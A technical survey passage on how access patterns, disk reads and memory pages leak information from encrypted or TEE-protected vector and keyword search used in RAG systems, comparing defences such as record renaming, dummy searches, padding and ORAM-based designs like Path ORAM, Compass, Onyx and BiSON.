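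Intel's newer TDX is harder to observe. Kaviani, Ozdarendeli and colleagues (2026) note in *Opal* that it hides a virtual machine's own page tables from the host, so the older method of reading the marks does not directly apply. But Jo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SparSEEty*, still observed a language model's page accesses inside a TDX machine and reconstructed both prompts and answers almost word for word. Their attack exploits a way of running the model that skips parts of its weights depending on the input. A vector search also reads different parts of its index for different questions, but Jo and colleagues did not test one.

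### From pages to individual records

A page often holds several records, so the operator can't always tell which one the search used. *Found in Translation* (Jia, Wong and Khandelwal, USENIX Security 2025) showed that the order in which the search reads pages can reveal the record. Suppose a search reads a page that holds records 58 and 90, and then a page that holds 12 and 63. If the index links 58 to 63 but has no link from 90 to either record on the second page, the search probably went from 58 to 63.

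Jia and colleagues trained a small language model to make such inferences over longer sequences. They treated the task as translating a sequence of pages into a sequence of the individual objects the program used. The slides for their talk, *A Generative Language Modeling Approach to Memory Access Pattern Attacks*, give the average accuracy for three applications.

| Application | Objects the attacker tried to identify | Average accuracy |
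|---|---|---|
| Recommendation model | table entries for a user's attributes | 71.7% |
| Vector search | records visited in an HNSW index | 93.4% |
| Medical language model | table entries for the words of a prompt | 99.9% |

For vector search, they stored 10,000 image descriptors in an HNSW index built with Faiss, a widely used open-source library. They trained the attack on about 22,500 searches and tested it on about 2,600 others. In the median search, it misidentified about 5% of the visited records. A simpler method that considered each page separately got 76% wrong in the median search, so most of the information came from the sequence of pages. An adapted version of *IHOP*, the attack on keyword search, got 92% wrong, partly because it assumes each page holds only one object.

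The monitoring added about half a millisecond to a search, so customers might not notice it. The attack also still worked when the page log contained some errors.

It assumes a lot about what the attacker knows, though. The attacker knows the software, how it arranges objects in memory, and what kinds of requests users make, and can run the program to produce training examples that pair pages with objects. In the vector-search test, the training and test searches ran over the same 10,000 descriptors. An operator could do the same with a public library of judgments, but would struggle with a law firm's private index, because it would need the embeddings that the TEE protects.

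The index was also small. Jia and colleagues used 10,000 descriptors instead of the million-descriptor version of the dataset because searches of the larger version would have visited each record too rarely for the attack to learn useful patterns. They ran the tests in Intel SGX and in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They did not control the hypervisor on Amazon's machines, so they collected the page log from inside the virtual machine and argued that a hypervisor could collect it too. Their results show that page accesses can identify records, but not that an operator could identify records this way in a large private corpus on current hardware.

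### Why a perfect TEE does not hide disk reads

Larger indexes create a second leak, because keeping them entirely in protected memory is rarely affordable. Rathee and colleagues argue that a company whose knowledge base receives perhaps 100 queries a second often can't justify the memory for the whole index. The cost is even harder to justify for a personal assistant that keeps a separate index for each user. An index of a million embeddings takes up 640 MB of memory, or 8 MB if the rest is on disk. For a million such users, using disk reduces the memory needed from 640 TB to 8 TB.

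The host's software carries out each disk read, so the operator can log which blocks the search reads without breaking into the TEE or exploiting a flaw in the processor.

This is why Rathee and colleagues say that even a perfect TEE cannot prevent the leak. Better hardware could stop the operator from observing memory pages, but it can't hide a request the operator must receive to fulfil. Kaviani and colleagues apply the same reasoning to protected virtual machines in the cloud, whose permanent storage is usually on remote systems that the provider manages.

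Disk reads may also be easier to interpret than page accesses. A text embedding of 768 numbers takes about 3 KB at standard precision, so a 4 KB block has room for only one. If the index stores each embedding with its list of neighbours, the block number nearly identifies the record, and the operator has little need for a translation step like the one in Jia and colleagues' study. Rathee and colleagues cite that study as evidence that accesses at this level of detail can identify vectors, but its experiments used memory pages, so accuracy may differ for disk reads.

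Rathee and colleagues require a defence to hide the reads even from an operator who knows the whole index and the usual distribution of questions, and who can alter what the disk returns. This operator is a stronger opponent than the curious server. Assuming that the operator knows the index is sensible for public collections and cautious for private ones, since part of a private corpus may leak later.

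A TEE can avoid selective reads by loading the whole corpus for every question. Kaviani and colleagues discuss this in connection with Google's plans for a private assistant memory, which would decrypt stored data inside a TEE for each request. Loading everything would hide which memories the assistant used. Reading the user's entire store for every question may be acceptable for a few hundred notes, but not for years of email.

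### Knowing which record, and knowing what it says

Identifying which object was accessed sometimes reveals its content. In Jia and colleagues' medical test, each object was the table entry for a word or part of a word, so a correct list of the objects accessed revealed the prompt. The conditions favoured the attacker because the prompts followed a template and used only 754 different words and word parts, and about 96% of the page accesses in the training data corresponded to a single possible entry.

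In RAG, the retrieved passages go into the prompt. If the language model runs in a TEE and looks up words in this way, an operator could try to recover the passages from the model's memory accesses, even if the search hides its own. The recovery would probably be less accurate for legal or clinical passages, which would use a much wider vocabulary than the medical prompts did.

In vector search, by contrast, the object accessed is a record in the index. Learning that a search visited record 63 reveals nothing about its contents. Jia and colleagues left it to future work to infer the question, or anything about it, from the visited records.

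Kaviani and colleagues claim that seeing which memories a system retrieves reveals nearly as much as seeing the question. This is true if the operator can read the records, and partly true if it has reliable labels for many of them. With a private corpus, the search path should help the operator group records, because it includes more records than the result and shows which ones the search compared, but it doesn't provide the labels.

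## Renaming, re-encryption, padding and dummy searches

An owner who finds it impractical to hide every access can still make the server's log less useful. The simplest measure is to rename the records. In Hua and Xiao's system, the owner shuffles the records into a secret random order before uploading them, and the client keeps a list of their new positions. The server then learns nothing from a record's position, such as which records came from the same cluster. But the new positions are fixed, so the server can still tell when the same record is accessed again.

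### Why a single renaming fails

Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed renaming leaves the input to their topic attack unchanged. The attack relies on the overlap weights w(i, j) introduced earlier, which compare the searches that returned record i with those that returned record j. Let φ(i) be the new name of record i, with no two records sharing a name. A search returns φ(i) under the new names exactly when it would have returned i under the old ones. If S(i) is the set of searches that returned i, and S′ and w′ are the same quantities under the new names, then S′(φ(i)) = S(i), and so

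w′(φ(i), φ(j)) = |S(i) ∩ S(j)| / |S(i) ∪ S(j)| = w(i, j).

In the earlier example with seven medical records, records 1 and 2 had a weight of 2/3. If the owner renames them "quartz" and "heron", the same three searches return at least one of them and the same two return both, so the weight is still 2/3. Encrypting the identifiers doesn't help either if the same identifier always produces the same ciphertext.

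Renaming does make known labels harder to obtain, but the version of the attack that needs only category proportions doesn't use them.

Hua and Xiao measured how much their shuffle leaves visible. For a sample of records, they listed the ten others that most consistently appeared in the same candidate sets, then checked how many were among the record's true ten nearest neighbours. With real test questions, 1.7% to 7.0% of the listed records were true neighbours, depending on the corpus. With 20,000 simulated searches, the range was 9.9% to 28.0%. Random guessing would have scored below 0.03%. The signal is fairly weak because each candidate set typically holds hundreds or thousands of records. However, it grows as the log gets longer, and the shuffle does not prevent this.

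### New names every 50 searches

The owner could try to limit leakage from permanent record names by changing them repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues tested this by dividing their 2,000 searches into windows and giving every record a new, unrelated name in each window. They tried windows of 50 to 500 searches.

The version of the attack that uses only category proportions did worse on AG News and Yahoo Answers than always guessing the most common category. The accuracy of the version that uses known labels depended on whether the server could still recognise the labelled records after each change. With windows of 50 searches, its accuracy on AG News was 76% if the server recognised them in every window, but 29% if it recognised them only in the first. On Yahoo Answers, its accuracy was 45% and 19%. Without any renaming, the attack had correctly labelled 84.3% of records on AG News and 64.9%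 on Yahoo Answers.

The 76% result is more worrying. Fifty searches overlap enough for the server to sort much of what they return, provided it starts with a few reliable labels. It might keep those labels if, for example, a known passage had an unusual length or another part of the system still used the old identifier.

Zhang and colleagues warn that the test is idealised and does not demonstrate a deployable defence. They assumed that the server could not link records across windows. To prevent such linking, a client would have to replace each record's ciphertext and storage location as well as its name, because either one would identify the record if left unchanged. AG News has 52,010 records, so renewing all of them every 50 searches means processing about 1,040 records per search, while each search returns only 100. With windows of 500 searches, this falls to about 104 records per search,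 but the server sees ten times as many searches under the same names.

### Dummy searches and a rebuilt index

Li and colleagues combine periodic re-encryption with dummy searches to hide the links in their HNSW graph. For each dummy, the client picks a random cluster and requests a random walk through its graph, about as deep as a real search. At a rate of 0.3, the client sends three dummies for every ten real searches. The design also pads every real path to a fixed length with visits to random neighbours, so the server cannot tell where the search ended.

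After a set number of searches, the system re-encrypts the embeddings, clusters them again from a new random start and rebuilds the graph. The client has to produce the new ciphertexts, because a server that produced them could link each one to the old record it replaced.

The table shows how these measures affected the simulated attack described earlier, in which the server observes 10,000 searches and infers the graph's links.

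| Dummy rate | Re-encryption | Links recovered | False-positive rate | Recall | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | never | 34.7% | 8.2% | 72.45% | 1.00× |
| 0.3 | never | 6.8% | 48.7% | 71.92% | 1.28× |
| 0.5 | never | 3.1% | 62.3% | 71.54% | 1.47× |
| none | every 5,000 searches | 19.2% | 14.5% | 72.45% | 1.00× |
| none | every 1,000 searches | 5.1% | 41.7% | 72.45% | 1.00× |
| 0.3 | every 1,000 searches | 1.1% | 83.5% | 71.92% | 1.28× |

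Li and colleagues write that dummy searches at a rate of 0.3 cut recall from 72.45% to 71.54%, but their table lists 71.54% for a rate of 0.5. Either way, the loss is less than one percentage point. It is a little puzzling that dummy searches affect the results of the real ones at all.

The benefit of the dummies is also surprisingly large. Adding three dummies for every ten real searches cut the number of recovered links by a factor of five, whereas the researchers' security bound accounts for a factor of only 1.3. The dummies are random walks between neighbours, which also follow true links, so it is unclear why they misled the attacker so badly. The proof treats real and dummy searches as indistinguishable because both perform the same operations on encrypted data. But the server also sees which records each path visits, and it could tell the two apart if real questions keep returning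 to a few active cases, since random walks would not.

The table shows no added search time for re-encryption because search time does not include rebuilding the index. Building the index for 100,000 passages took 398 seconds. If each rebuild took as long, rebuilding every 1,000 searches would add about 0.4 seconds of work per search, compared with 1.29 seconds for the search itself. An office that asks 250 questions a day would need to rebuild about every four days, which it could do overnight.

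A more serious doubt is whether a rebuild changes the record identifiers. Li and colleagues list the ciphertexts, the clusters and the layers of the graph as changing, but not the identifiers. If the identifiers stayed the same, the server could combine its logs from before and after the rebuild, and Zhang and colleagues' proof would apply. Even the old links would then remain informative, because the embeddings do not change and passages that were close in meaning before the rebuild are still close after it. New identifiers would prevent the server from connecting the two sets of logs.

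Li and colleagues tested their own defence against an attack they had chosen and simulated. They based it on *IHOP*, the keyword attack, but describe no version that accounts for dummies. Their results show that the defence defeats that attack, but in other tests, attackers who accounted for a defence often recovered most of what it had hidden.

### Decoys that change and decoys that stay

Isozaki and colleagues compared two ways of adding decoys to the cluster requests in their encrypted image search. In one, the client adds newly chosen random clusters to each request. In the other, every cluster belongs to a permanent group, and the client requests the whole group whenever it needs any cluster in it.

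Random decoys fail if the server can tell that several searches repeat the same question. Suppose the real request is for cluster 63. The client requests {63, 12, 90} on Monday, {63, 41, 7} on Tuesday and {63, 58, 22} on Wednesday. Only 63 appears in all three sets, so the server can identify it as the real request. With a permanent group, the client requests {63, 12, 90} every time, and the server cannot tell which of the three clusters is the real one.

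The researchers measured how many of each cluster's ten nearest neighbours the server could identify from 10,000 searches. They also scored how well the server could group small clusters by the large cluster they belonged to, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. With either kind of decoy, each search requested 128 large and 128 small clusters instead of 16 and 64.

| Decoys | Does the server compare repeated searches? | Neighbours of large clusters | Neighbours of small clusters | Grouping score |
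|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 72% | 22% | 0.99 |
| random | no | 52% | 8% | 0.98 |
| random | yes | 72% | 22% | 0.99 |
| permanent groups | no | 2% | 5% | 0.65 |
| permanent groups | yes | 2% | 5% | 0.65 |

Random decoys barely affected the grouping score, even when the server made no comparisons, because they average out over thousands of searches. Permanent groups did much better, but the server still learns which groups a search requested, and two searches for the same groups still look alike. Each group should also contain unrelated clusters, because if they all concerned valve injuries, hiding which one the client wanted would protect very little.

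Decoys do not change which records the client finally selects, so recall stayed at 0.90 in the more accurate configuration. They do slow the search, which took 5.9 seconds without decoys and 15.3 seconds with these groups. Groups four times as large lowered the grouping score to 0.28 and recovery of small clusters' neighbours to 0.1%, but each search took almost 58 seconds.

Hua and Xiao also use random decoys. In their basic system, the two servers jointly work out which records are candidates, and both see the result. Decoys would be pointless if a server had already seen the real candidates, so in the padded version each server sends the client only its share of the result, which is meaningless alone. The client combines the shares, adds random records to the candidates and requests them all together. It discards the extra records before ranking the rest.

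With two decoys for every real candidate, the share of neighbours the server identified fell by 39% to 57%. On the corpus where the leak had been worst, it fell from 28.0% to 12.0%. But none of the 20,000 searches in this test repeated an earlier one. Isozaki and colleagues' result suggests that repeated questions would weaken the protection, at least if the server could recognise them. A scheduled report might run exactly the same query every morning, though people rarely type the same question twice. For stronger protection against a growing log, Hua and Xiao recommend that the owner periodically reshuffle and re-encrypt the whole index.

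### Padding and noise in keyword search

In keyword search, the number of matches helps an attacker identify the word, so designers have tried to disguise that number. *Hiding the Access Pattern is Not Enough* tests three such defences against its own attack, which combines the number of matches with how often the client searches for each word.

Chen and colleagues add random errors to the index. At the strongest setting in the test, each document that lacks a word has a 10% chance of matching it anyway, and each document that contains the word has a 0.1% chance of not matching. If a share v of documents contain the word, the expected share that match is

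v′ = 0.999v + 0.1(1 − v).

In the law firm's 1,000 files, "injury" would go from 300 matches to about 370 and "valve" from 120 to about 208. An attacker who doesn't know about the errors would look for the wrong counts, but one who does can apply the same formula to every word in its own list and still easily tell the two words apart. Rare words are better protected. Searches for a word in five files and a word in 15 would return about 104 and 113 files, a gap no larger than the typical random variation.

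Patel and colleagues store a separate copy of each document for every word it contains, so searches for different words never return overlapping results for the server to compare. They disguise the number of records each search returns by adding random noise, plus a constant large enough that the total added is practically never negative. With 1,000 keywords and the strongest setting tested, the constant is about 1,025 records per search. But the attacker can calculate the constant and subtract it. The remaining noise has a standard deviation of about 28 records, which is small compared with the counts for common words, which appear in thousands of the test collection's roughly 33,000 emails. The scheme's formal guarantee covers only words whose counts differ by a single document.

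Demertzis and colleagues round the number of results up to the next power of a fixed number. If that number is four, every word with between 65 and 256 matches returns 256 records. A collection of 33,000 emails produces at most nine different result sizes under this rule. Knowing the rule does not help an attacker undo the rounding.

The table shows the share of searches that the attack recovered from the Lucene emails, with 1,000 keywords and about 250 searches. Without a defence, it recovered 37%.

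| Defence | Attacker ignores the defence | Attacker allows for it | Extra data returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors (Chen and colleagues) | 1.4% | 30% | over 400% |
| Noisy padding (Patel and colleagues) | 2.4% | 35% | over 400% |
| Rounding up to powers of four (Demertzis and colleagues) | 2.7% | 23% | under 300% |

All three defences look excellent against an attacker who ignores them, but the first two achieve very little against one who allows for them, and they return more than five times as much data as an undefended search. Rounding is more effective and has less overhead, but the server can still tell when the client repeats a search, and how often each search is repeated accounts for part of the remaining 23%.

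Later attacks have adapted similarly. In *S-Leak*, the attacker applies the client's padding rule to its own sample of similar documents before comparing the two. *Peekaboo, I See Your Queries* (2025) reports that its best attacks remained accurate against obfuscated access patterns when the attacker obfuscated its own documents to match. *S-Leak* suggests that designers have neglected to keep these defences' settings secret. Secrecy might help for a while, but cryptographers normally assume that an attacker knows everything except the key. That assumption seems wise here, since the server's operator may have supplied the search software.

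Dummy keyword searches could disguise how often the client looks for each word, but *Hiding the Access Pattern is Not Enough* identifies several difficulties. The timing may reveal which searches are dummies. The client needs a list of plausible words to draw from, which it may not want to store. An attacker who knows how the client chooses its dummies can also adjust the observed frequencies to account for them. From a test on a small dataset, Oya and Kerschbaum conclude that even PANCAKE, a defence that makes every stored item look equally popular, might not protect enough when each search depends on the one before.

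Another option is to make several words return the same set of documents, so that the server's operator can't tell which word the client searched for. This adds the least overhead when the words already appear in mostly the same documents. But such words usually have related meanings, so an operator who narrows a search down to a handful of medical terms may still learn enough about its subject to compromise the client's privacy.

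### What a fixed number of results already hides

A top-k vector search does not need this padding to hide its result counts, because it returns k records for every query. The server therefore never sees the varying counts that Chen, Patel, Demertzis and their colleagues try to disguise.

Document sizes have to be hidden separately. Hua and Xiao pad every document to the same length before encrypting it and split longer ones into several records. An observer then can't tell records apart by length, but every record must be stored at the maximum size.

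The benefit of a fixed k can disappear if an earlier stage of the search returns a variable number of records. Hua and Xiao's servers first select every record within a certain distance of the question. On one corpus of 2.7 million documents, the median search produced 1,952 candidates, but one search in 20 produced more than 8,191. The number of candidates indicates how crowded the corpus is near the question. Adding decoys in proportion to the candidates does not hide this number, because a server that knows the ratio can calculate it from the total. Hua and Xiao also describe a version that pads every request to the same number of records, with a separate rule for searches that exceed it.

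A fixed k also does nothing to hide which records appear together.

### What wrong results would do to an answer

False results need not affect the model's answer if the client removes them before building the prompt. After decrypting the records, the client can check whether a passage contains "Halden", or rank the passages again by their similarity to the question. False results still use bandwidth and time.

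Software that skipped this check could fill the prompt with false matches. If 15 of the firm's 1,000 files mention Halden, the strongest setting from Chen and colleagues would return about 98 false matches alongside them. In a vector search with a fixed k, decoys would push out relevant passages if they counted toward k instead of being added to the k results.

Missing results are harder to deal with because the client can't restore a passage it never received. At an error rate of 0.1% per file, a search with 15 relevant files has a 1.5% chance of missing at least one. Chen and colleagues introduce the errors when they build the index, so a file missing from one search for a word would be missing from every search for that word until the owner rebuilt the index. They store documents redundantly to compensate for some of the errors.

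How much a missing file matters depends on the question. If a partner asks for the usual terms of a Halden settlement, the other 14 files are probably enough to answer correctly. But one missing file could make the answer wrong if the partner asks for the largest settlement, or whether the firm has ever conceded liability. Nothing in the model's input would show that a file was missing, and the model might well answer with confidence.

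None of the tests described here measured this. Li and colleagues, Isozaki and colleagues, and Hua and Xiao report how well their systems retrieve the right records, and the keyword tests measured how many searches were recovered and how much extra data was needed. Recall is a poor substitute for testing the answers, because it counts every missing passage equally, whether the passage repeats information in the others or contains the only exception.

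## Oblivious RAM: moving the data after every access

A server can exploit a renamed corpus because each record keeps its new name for a while. With oblivious RAM (ORAM), the client gives a record a new location and a new ciphertext after every access. Goldreich and Ostrovsky developed the idea between 1987 and 1996 to protect software from piracy by hiding how a program uses memory.

A client could get this protection by downloading, re-encrypting and re-uploading the whole corpus for every access, but practical designs move only a small part of it each time.

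### Path ORAM, step by step

*Path ORAM* (Stefanov, van Dijk and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known design. The server stores a binary tree in which each node is a bucket with room for a few equal-sized encrypted blocks, typically four. A block might hold a passage, or an embedding and its list of neighbours. The client fills unused places with dummy blocks, which look like real ones once encrypted.

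Besides the key, the client keeps a position map and a stash. The position map assigns each block to one leaf of the tree. The stash is a small local store for blocks that don't fit in the tree. A block is always either in the stash or on the path from the root to its assigned leaf.

Suppose the tree has four leaves, numbered 0 to 3, and the client wants passage 63, which the position map assigns to leaf 1.

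1. The client picks a new leaf for passage 63 at random, say leaf 2, and updates the position map.
2. It reads every bucket on the path from the root to leaf 1, decrypts them and puts the real blocks in the stash. Passage 63 is now in the stash, if it wasn't there already.
3. It uses the passage, or changes it.
4. It writes the same buckets back, starting at the leaf and filling them from the stash. Each block goes as deep as its own assigned leaf allows. The client adds dummies where there is room and encrypts everything afresh, so even unchanged blocks look new.

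The paths to leaves 1 and 2 have only the root in common, so passage 63 goes back into the root, or stays in the stash if the root is full. Later accesses to other records can move it down towards leaf 2. When the client next retrieves passage 63, it reads the path to leaf 2. The server has then seen reads of paths 1 and 2, which would be just as likely if the client had retrieved two unrelated passages.

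### What one access costs

A tree of height 20 has 21 levels, counting the root. With four blocks per bucket, a path holds 21 × 4 = 84 blocks. The client reads 84 blocks and writes 84 blocks, so it moves 168 to use one. For a tree of height L with Z blocks per bucket, the total is

2Z(L + 1).

A tree of height 20 has just over a million leaves, enough for a corpus of about a million blocks. If each block is 4 KB, one access moves 672 KB, whereas downloading and re-uploading the corpus would move about 8 GB. The server needs about eight block-sized slots for every real block.

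The position map takes 20 bits per block, or about 2.6 MB for a million blocks. A client that can't spare the memory can store the map on the server in a second, smaller ORAM. A 4 KB block holds about 1,600 map entries, so the second ORAM needs only about 640 blocks, and the client has to store only the positions of those blocks. This adds an extra access and an extra round trip.

The stash could in principle overflow, and the ORAM would then fail. With five blocks per bucket, Stefanov and colleagues prove that the chance of the stash needing to hold more than R blocks after any given access is at most

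14 × 0.6^R.

For a stash of 100 blocks, that is less than one in 10²⁰. Their experiments suggest that four blocks per bucket are enough and that the stash is usually empty after an access.

### The guarantee, and a limit on how cheap it can get

Let A(y) be everything the server observes while the client carries out a sequence of requests y. An ORAM is secure if

A(y) ≈ A(z)

for any two sequences y and z of the same length, where ≈ again means that no efficient test can tell the two sides apart. Path ORAM meets this definition because the client chooses a fresh random leaf for every access and reveals each choice only once. Whatever the client asked for, the server sees any particular sequence of M leaves with probability (1/2^L)^M.

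The server therefore can't tell which record the client used, when it last used that record, whether two requests were for the same one, or whether the client was reading or writing. The topic attack on vector search fails because it depends on recognising records from one search to the next. But the definition compares only sequences of the same length, and Stefanov and colleagues explicitly leave out when and how often the client makes requests.

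Better engineering can reduce the cost only so far. Goldreich and Ostrovsky showed that the number of blocks moved per access must grow at least with the logarithm of the number stored, but their proof applied only to designs that treat blocks as sealed units. In 2018, Larsen and Nielsen, in *Yes, There is an Oblivious RAM Lower Bound!*, removed that restriction. Hubáček, Koucký and colleagues (2019), in *Stronger Lower Bounds for Online ORAM*, credit them with the first general bound for any online ORAM, meaning one that must answer each request before it knows the next. If n is the number of blocks stored, the bound is

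blocks moved per access = Ω(log n).

A graph search needs an online ORAM, because the client can't choose the next record until it has read the current one.

The bound describes how overhead grows, so the constant factors could still be smaller. The base-2 logarithm of a million is 20, while Path ORAM moves 168 blocks. The usual model also assumes that the server only stores data. Stefanov and colleagues mention later designs whose bandwidth overhead stays constant because the server also computes on the data. Without server computation, the main ways to greatly reduce the data transferred in a private search are to access fewer records or use smaller blocks.

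### From hidden accesses to a hidden search

ORAM hides what each access is for, but not how many accesses a search makes. Naveed (2015), in *The Fallacy of Composition of Oblivious RAM and Searchable Encryption*, studied the consequences for keyword search using the Enron emails and English Wikipedia, and concluded that removing all leakage from searchable encryption is impossible. The schemes in the study either were less efficient than downloading the whole collection for a large fraction of searches, or did not meaningfully reduce the leakage.

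For the law firm's 1,000 files, a tree of height 10 has enough leaves, and each path holds 44 blocks. Each access reads a path and writes it back, which moves 88 blocks. If each file fits in one block, fetching the 300 files that contain "injury" one at a time moves 300 × 88 = 26,400 blocks, and fetching the 15 that mention Halden moves 1,320. Downloading the whole collection moves only 1,000. The server could still tell a search with 300 matches from one with 15 unless the client padded every search to the same number of accesses.

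A client can cap the number of matches it fetches, but then it misses some. In the preprint *Compass*, Zhu, Patel and colleagues (2025) built a keyword search over ORAM to compare with their own vector search. They report that on 8.8 million web passages, even 10,000 entries per word were too few to match the accuracy of ordinary keyword ranking.

Top-k search suits ORAM much better, because k is small and does not depend on the question. Fetching five passages from a corpus of a million transfers 5 × 168 = 840 blocks. To protect a RAG system, though, the client has to use ORAM both to search the index and to fetch the passages. If it hides the search but then requests passages 63, 64 and 66 by number, the server has the same log as before, and if it hides only the fetch, the server can follow the path through the index.

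The number of accesses must also be the same for every question. An ordinary HNSW search stops when it finds no closer record, which takes more steps in some parts of the graph than in others. A private version has to run for a fixed number of steps. If the search finishes early, it adds dummy accesses, which take extra time. If the search needs more steps, it stops at the limit anyway, which may reduce recall.

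The indexes for keyword and date filters also need oblivious RAM. If the system looks up "Halden" or "since 2023" in an ordinary encrypted index, the attacks on keyword and range search still work.

### Compass: a graph search over ORAM

In Compass, each ORAM block holds a record's embedding and the list of its neighbours. The client runs the whole search, and the server only stores the ORAM tree.

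Combining HNSW and ORAM directly would be far too slow. Zhu and colleagues found that an ordinary search with good accuracy takes 36 steps and reads more than 1,000 records on a standard collection of a million image descriptors. At 168 blocks per record, one question would require over 168,000 blocks. Compass uses three techniques to reduce this overhead.

Directional neighbour filtering reduces the number of records the client fetches. The client keeps a copy of every embedding, compressed to 1% to 3% of its original size. At each step it uses these copies to estimate which neighbours lie closest to the question, and fetches the full embeddings of only those. The compressed copies are too coarse to produce the final ranking, but accurate enough to show which direction to search. The reported reduction is about tenfold.

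Speculative neighbour prefetch reduces the number of round trips. An ordinary search explores the neighbours of the best candidate and then chooses again. Compass explores several of the best candidates at once, since the search will probably need them soon. This cuts the number of steps by a factor of 2 to 16.

The third technique adapts the ORAM itself to graph search. The client sends all the requests for one step together and writes nothing back until the search is over. If it needs a record on a path it has already read in the same search, it requests a random unread path instead, so the server always sees the same number of different paths. The published version builds on Ring ORAM, a relative of Path ORAM that usually reads one block from each bucket on a path instead of every block.

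In the preprint, which still used Path ORAM, Zhu and colleagues also tested the plain version without this adaptation. On MS MARCO, the collection of 8.8 million web passages, the number of round trips rose from 16 to 2,500 and the search took 209 seconds.

In the preprint's settings for MS MARCO, each search makes a fixed number of requests in the bottom layer, in 14 rounds of 192. The client pads any round that has fewer than 192 useful records to fetch. If the collection is so small that a search would request more paths than the tree has, the client downloads everything, shuffles it and writes it back.

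### Accuracy and speed

Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy by the rank of the first relevant result. A search scores 1 if that result comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on down to tenth place, and they averaged these scores. Compass was within 0.02 of ordinary HNSW on all four test collections. On MS MARCO, Compass scored 0.35, ordinary HNSW 0.36 and a search through every embedding 0.37. Since even the exhaustive search scored far below 1, the encryption accounts for very little of Compass's shortfall.

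This measure gives a search a perfect score for putting one relevant passage first, even if it misses the rest. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a RAG model would receive the one file that contradicts the others.

For the speed tests, the researchers simulated a client and server in different regions, with a 400-megabit-per-second connection and an 80-millisecond round trip. The user waited between 0.59 and 1.28 seconds for results, depending on the collection. That seems tolerable for a single search, since the model may take several seconds to answer.

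Much of the wait is probably network delay. In the preprint, a search took 8 to 16 round trips on average. Searches of the smallest collection, which had 100,000 embeddings, averaged eight, one of which appears to be the write-back after the user has the results. At 80 milliseconds each, the other seven would take 0.56 seconds, nearly all of the roughly 0.6 seconds in the published results. A closer server would reduce this delay, but more bandwidth would not help much.

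These times cover only the search through the index. Compass returns document identifiers and scores, so a RAG system would still have to fetch the passages through a separate ORAM. That should take little time compared with the search. Fetching five passages padded to 2 KB each would transfer about 1.7 MB under Path ORAM, and the client could request all five in one round trip.

### What stays visible when a model searches repeatedly

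Compass protects against a server that tampers with data as well as one that only observes. The client keeps a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole tree and checks every reply against it to detect altered or replayed data. The server can't learn the question, the results, their lengths, or whether someone has asked the same thing before.

According to Zhu and colleagues, the server can still tell whether a user is searching, adding a document or deleting one. It also sees roughly how much data each user stores and when each request arrives. The law firm's provider would notice a week of heavy uploading followed by a burst of late-night searches, and could compare the dates with a court calendar.

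Delays add up when a RAG model searches several times before it answers. Zhu and colleagues caution that the round trips may be a concern for systems that chain searches to complete one task. At the published speeds, five searches in a row would take between 3 and 6.4 seconds. A search may also have to wait for the previous one to finish writing back, though this will often happen while the model is still processing the previous results.

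Chained searches also reveal how many searches a question needed, which ORAM does not try to hide. Its guarantee only covers sequences of the same length. If the model looks up a single settlement in one search but needs five to compare the firm's position across several disputes, the server can tell the two kinds of question apart. The gaps between searches might reveal more, because the model takes longer to read some passages than others. None of the experiments described here measured how much an operator could infer from the number or timing of searches.

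A system could hide the number of searches by always making five for each question, at set intervals. Dummy searches would look like real ones here, unlike the random decoys in the cluster-based image search, because every search consists of the same number of requests for random paths. But simple questions would take as long to answer as complicated ones, and if a question needed six searches, the system would have to omit the last.

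### Onyx: ORAM inside protected hardware

Most of the network delay disappears if the ORAM client runs next to the storage. Rathee and colleagues put the client in a TEE on the cloud machine and keep the index on that machine's solid-state drive. The user can then send one encrypted question and get one reply, and ORAM hides the disk reads that the operator could otherwise log.

Compass can run this way, but it uses the drive inefficiently. On an index of 20 million embeddings of 3 KB each, it needed at least four virtual processors and eight units of drive capacity to answer about 50 questions a second, and each question took about 160 milliseconds. A drive limits both how many reads it can make and how much data it can transfer per second. Compass fetches large blocks to save round trips, while its ORAM makes many small reads to read less data, so together they strain both limits.

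Onyx reverses these roles. Its ORAM can make fewer reads because the logarithmic bound applies to the amount of data moved, not the number of requests. Each node in its tree has eight children instead of two, so a path has about a third as many levels. It also keeps the bookkeeping for each bucket in the TEE's memory and reads whole buckets at once when reshuffling them. The table applies Rathee and colleagues' approximate formulas to a million blocks.

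| Design | Disk requests per access | Blocks of data moved per access |
|---|---|---|
| Ring ORAM | 50 | 60 |
| Path ORAM, three tree levels per disk page | 13 | 370 |
| Onyx | 7 | 80 |

Putting several levels of Path ORAM's tree on one page saves requests, but each page then includes buckets that the access doesn't need.

The search reads less data by using each embedding at three levels of precision. It navigates the graph using low-precision copies of 8 to 96 bytes each, which are held in memory. Whenever it visits a record, it reads the record's list of neighbours and a more precise copy of its embedding from the drive. At the end, it uses these more precise copies to discard most of the candidates and reads full embeddings only for the rest. The numbers of records visited and full embeddings read are fixed in advance, so neither depends on the question.

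On the index of 20 million embeddings, Onyx answered about 70 questions a second at 90% recall, with 12 milliseconds of latency. It needed one virtual processor, 4 GB of memory and one unit of drive capacity. Five searches in a row would take about 60 milliseconds if the model ran close by, so chained searches are no longer too slow. The operator can still count the searches and time them.

The speed depends on trusting the TEE. Its memory holds the position map and the compressed embeddings, and an operator who could see which pages the program used might work out which record it was about to request, which would defeat the ORAM on the drive. Rathee and colleagues exclude such attacks from their guarantee. EnigMap, an earlier design, also hides the ORAM client's own memory accesses, but Onyx does not. Like Compass, Onyx returns only the keys of the nearest records, so the passages need separate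 protection.

### A billion records

*BiSON* (Das, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) extends ORAM-based search to a billion encrypted embeddings, using a new ORAM designed to work from disk. The paper reports up to 28 times less communication than Compass, up to 23.5 times lower latency, and accuracy comparable to unencrypted search.

Both factors are best cases, and a distant user would notice less of the speedup. Dividing Compass's 0.59 seconds by 23.5 gives 25 milliseconds, but one round trip on the same 80-millisecond connection takes longer than that. The reduction in communication may matter more to a distant user with a large corpus.

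Client memory also matters at this scale. In the preprint, Compass's client needed 334 MB for MS MARCO, or about 38 bytes per record, mostly for the compressed embeddings. At that rate, a billion records would need 38 GB, more memory than an ordinary laptop has. A design for such a corpus has to shrink the client's data or move it to a larger machine that the owner trusts.

### Many users, one corpus

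Compass requires users to trust only their own device, which suits one person with a private archive. It raises a problem for an office of 50 lawyers sharing an archive. Zhu and colleagues do not address this case. They give each client its own documents and index, and say that sharing is not a focus.

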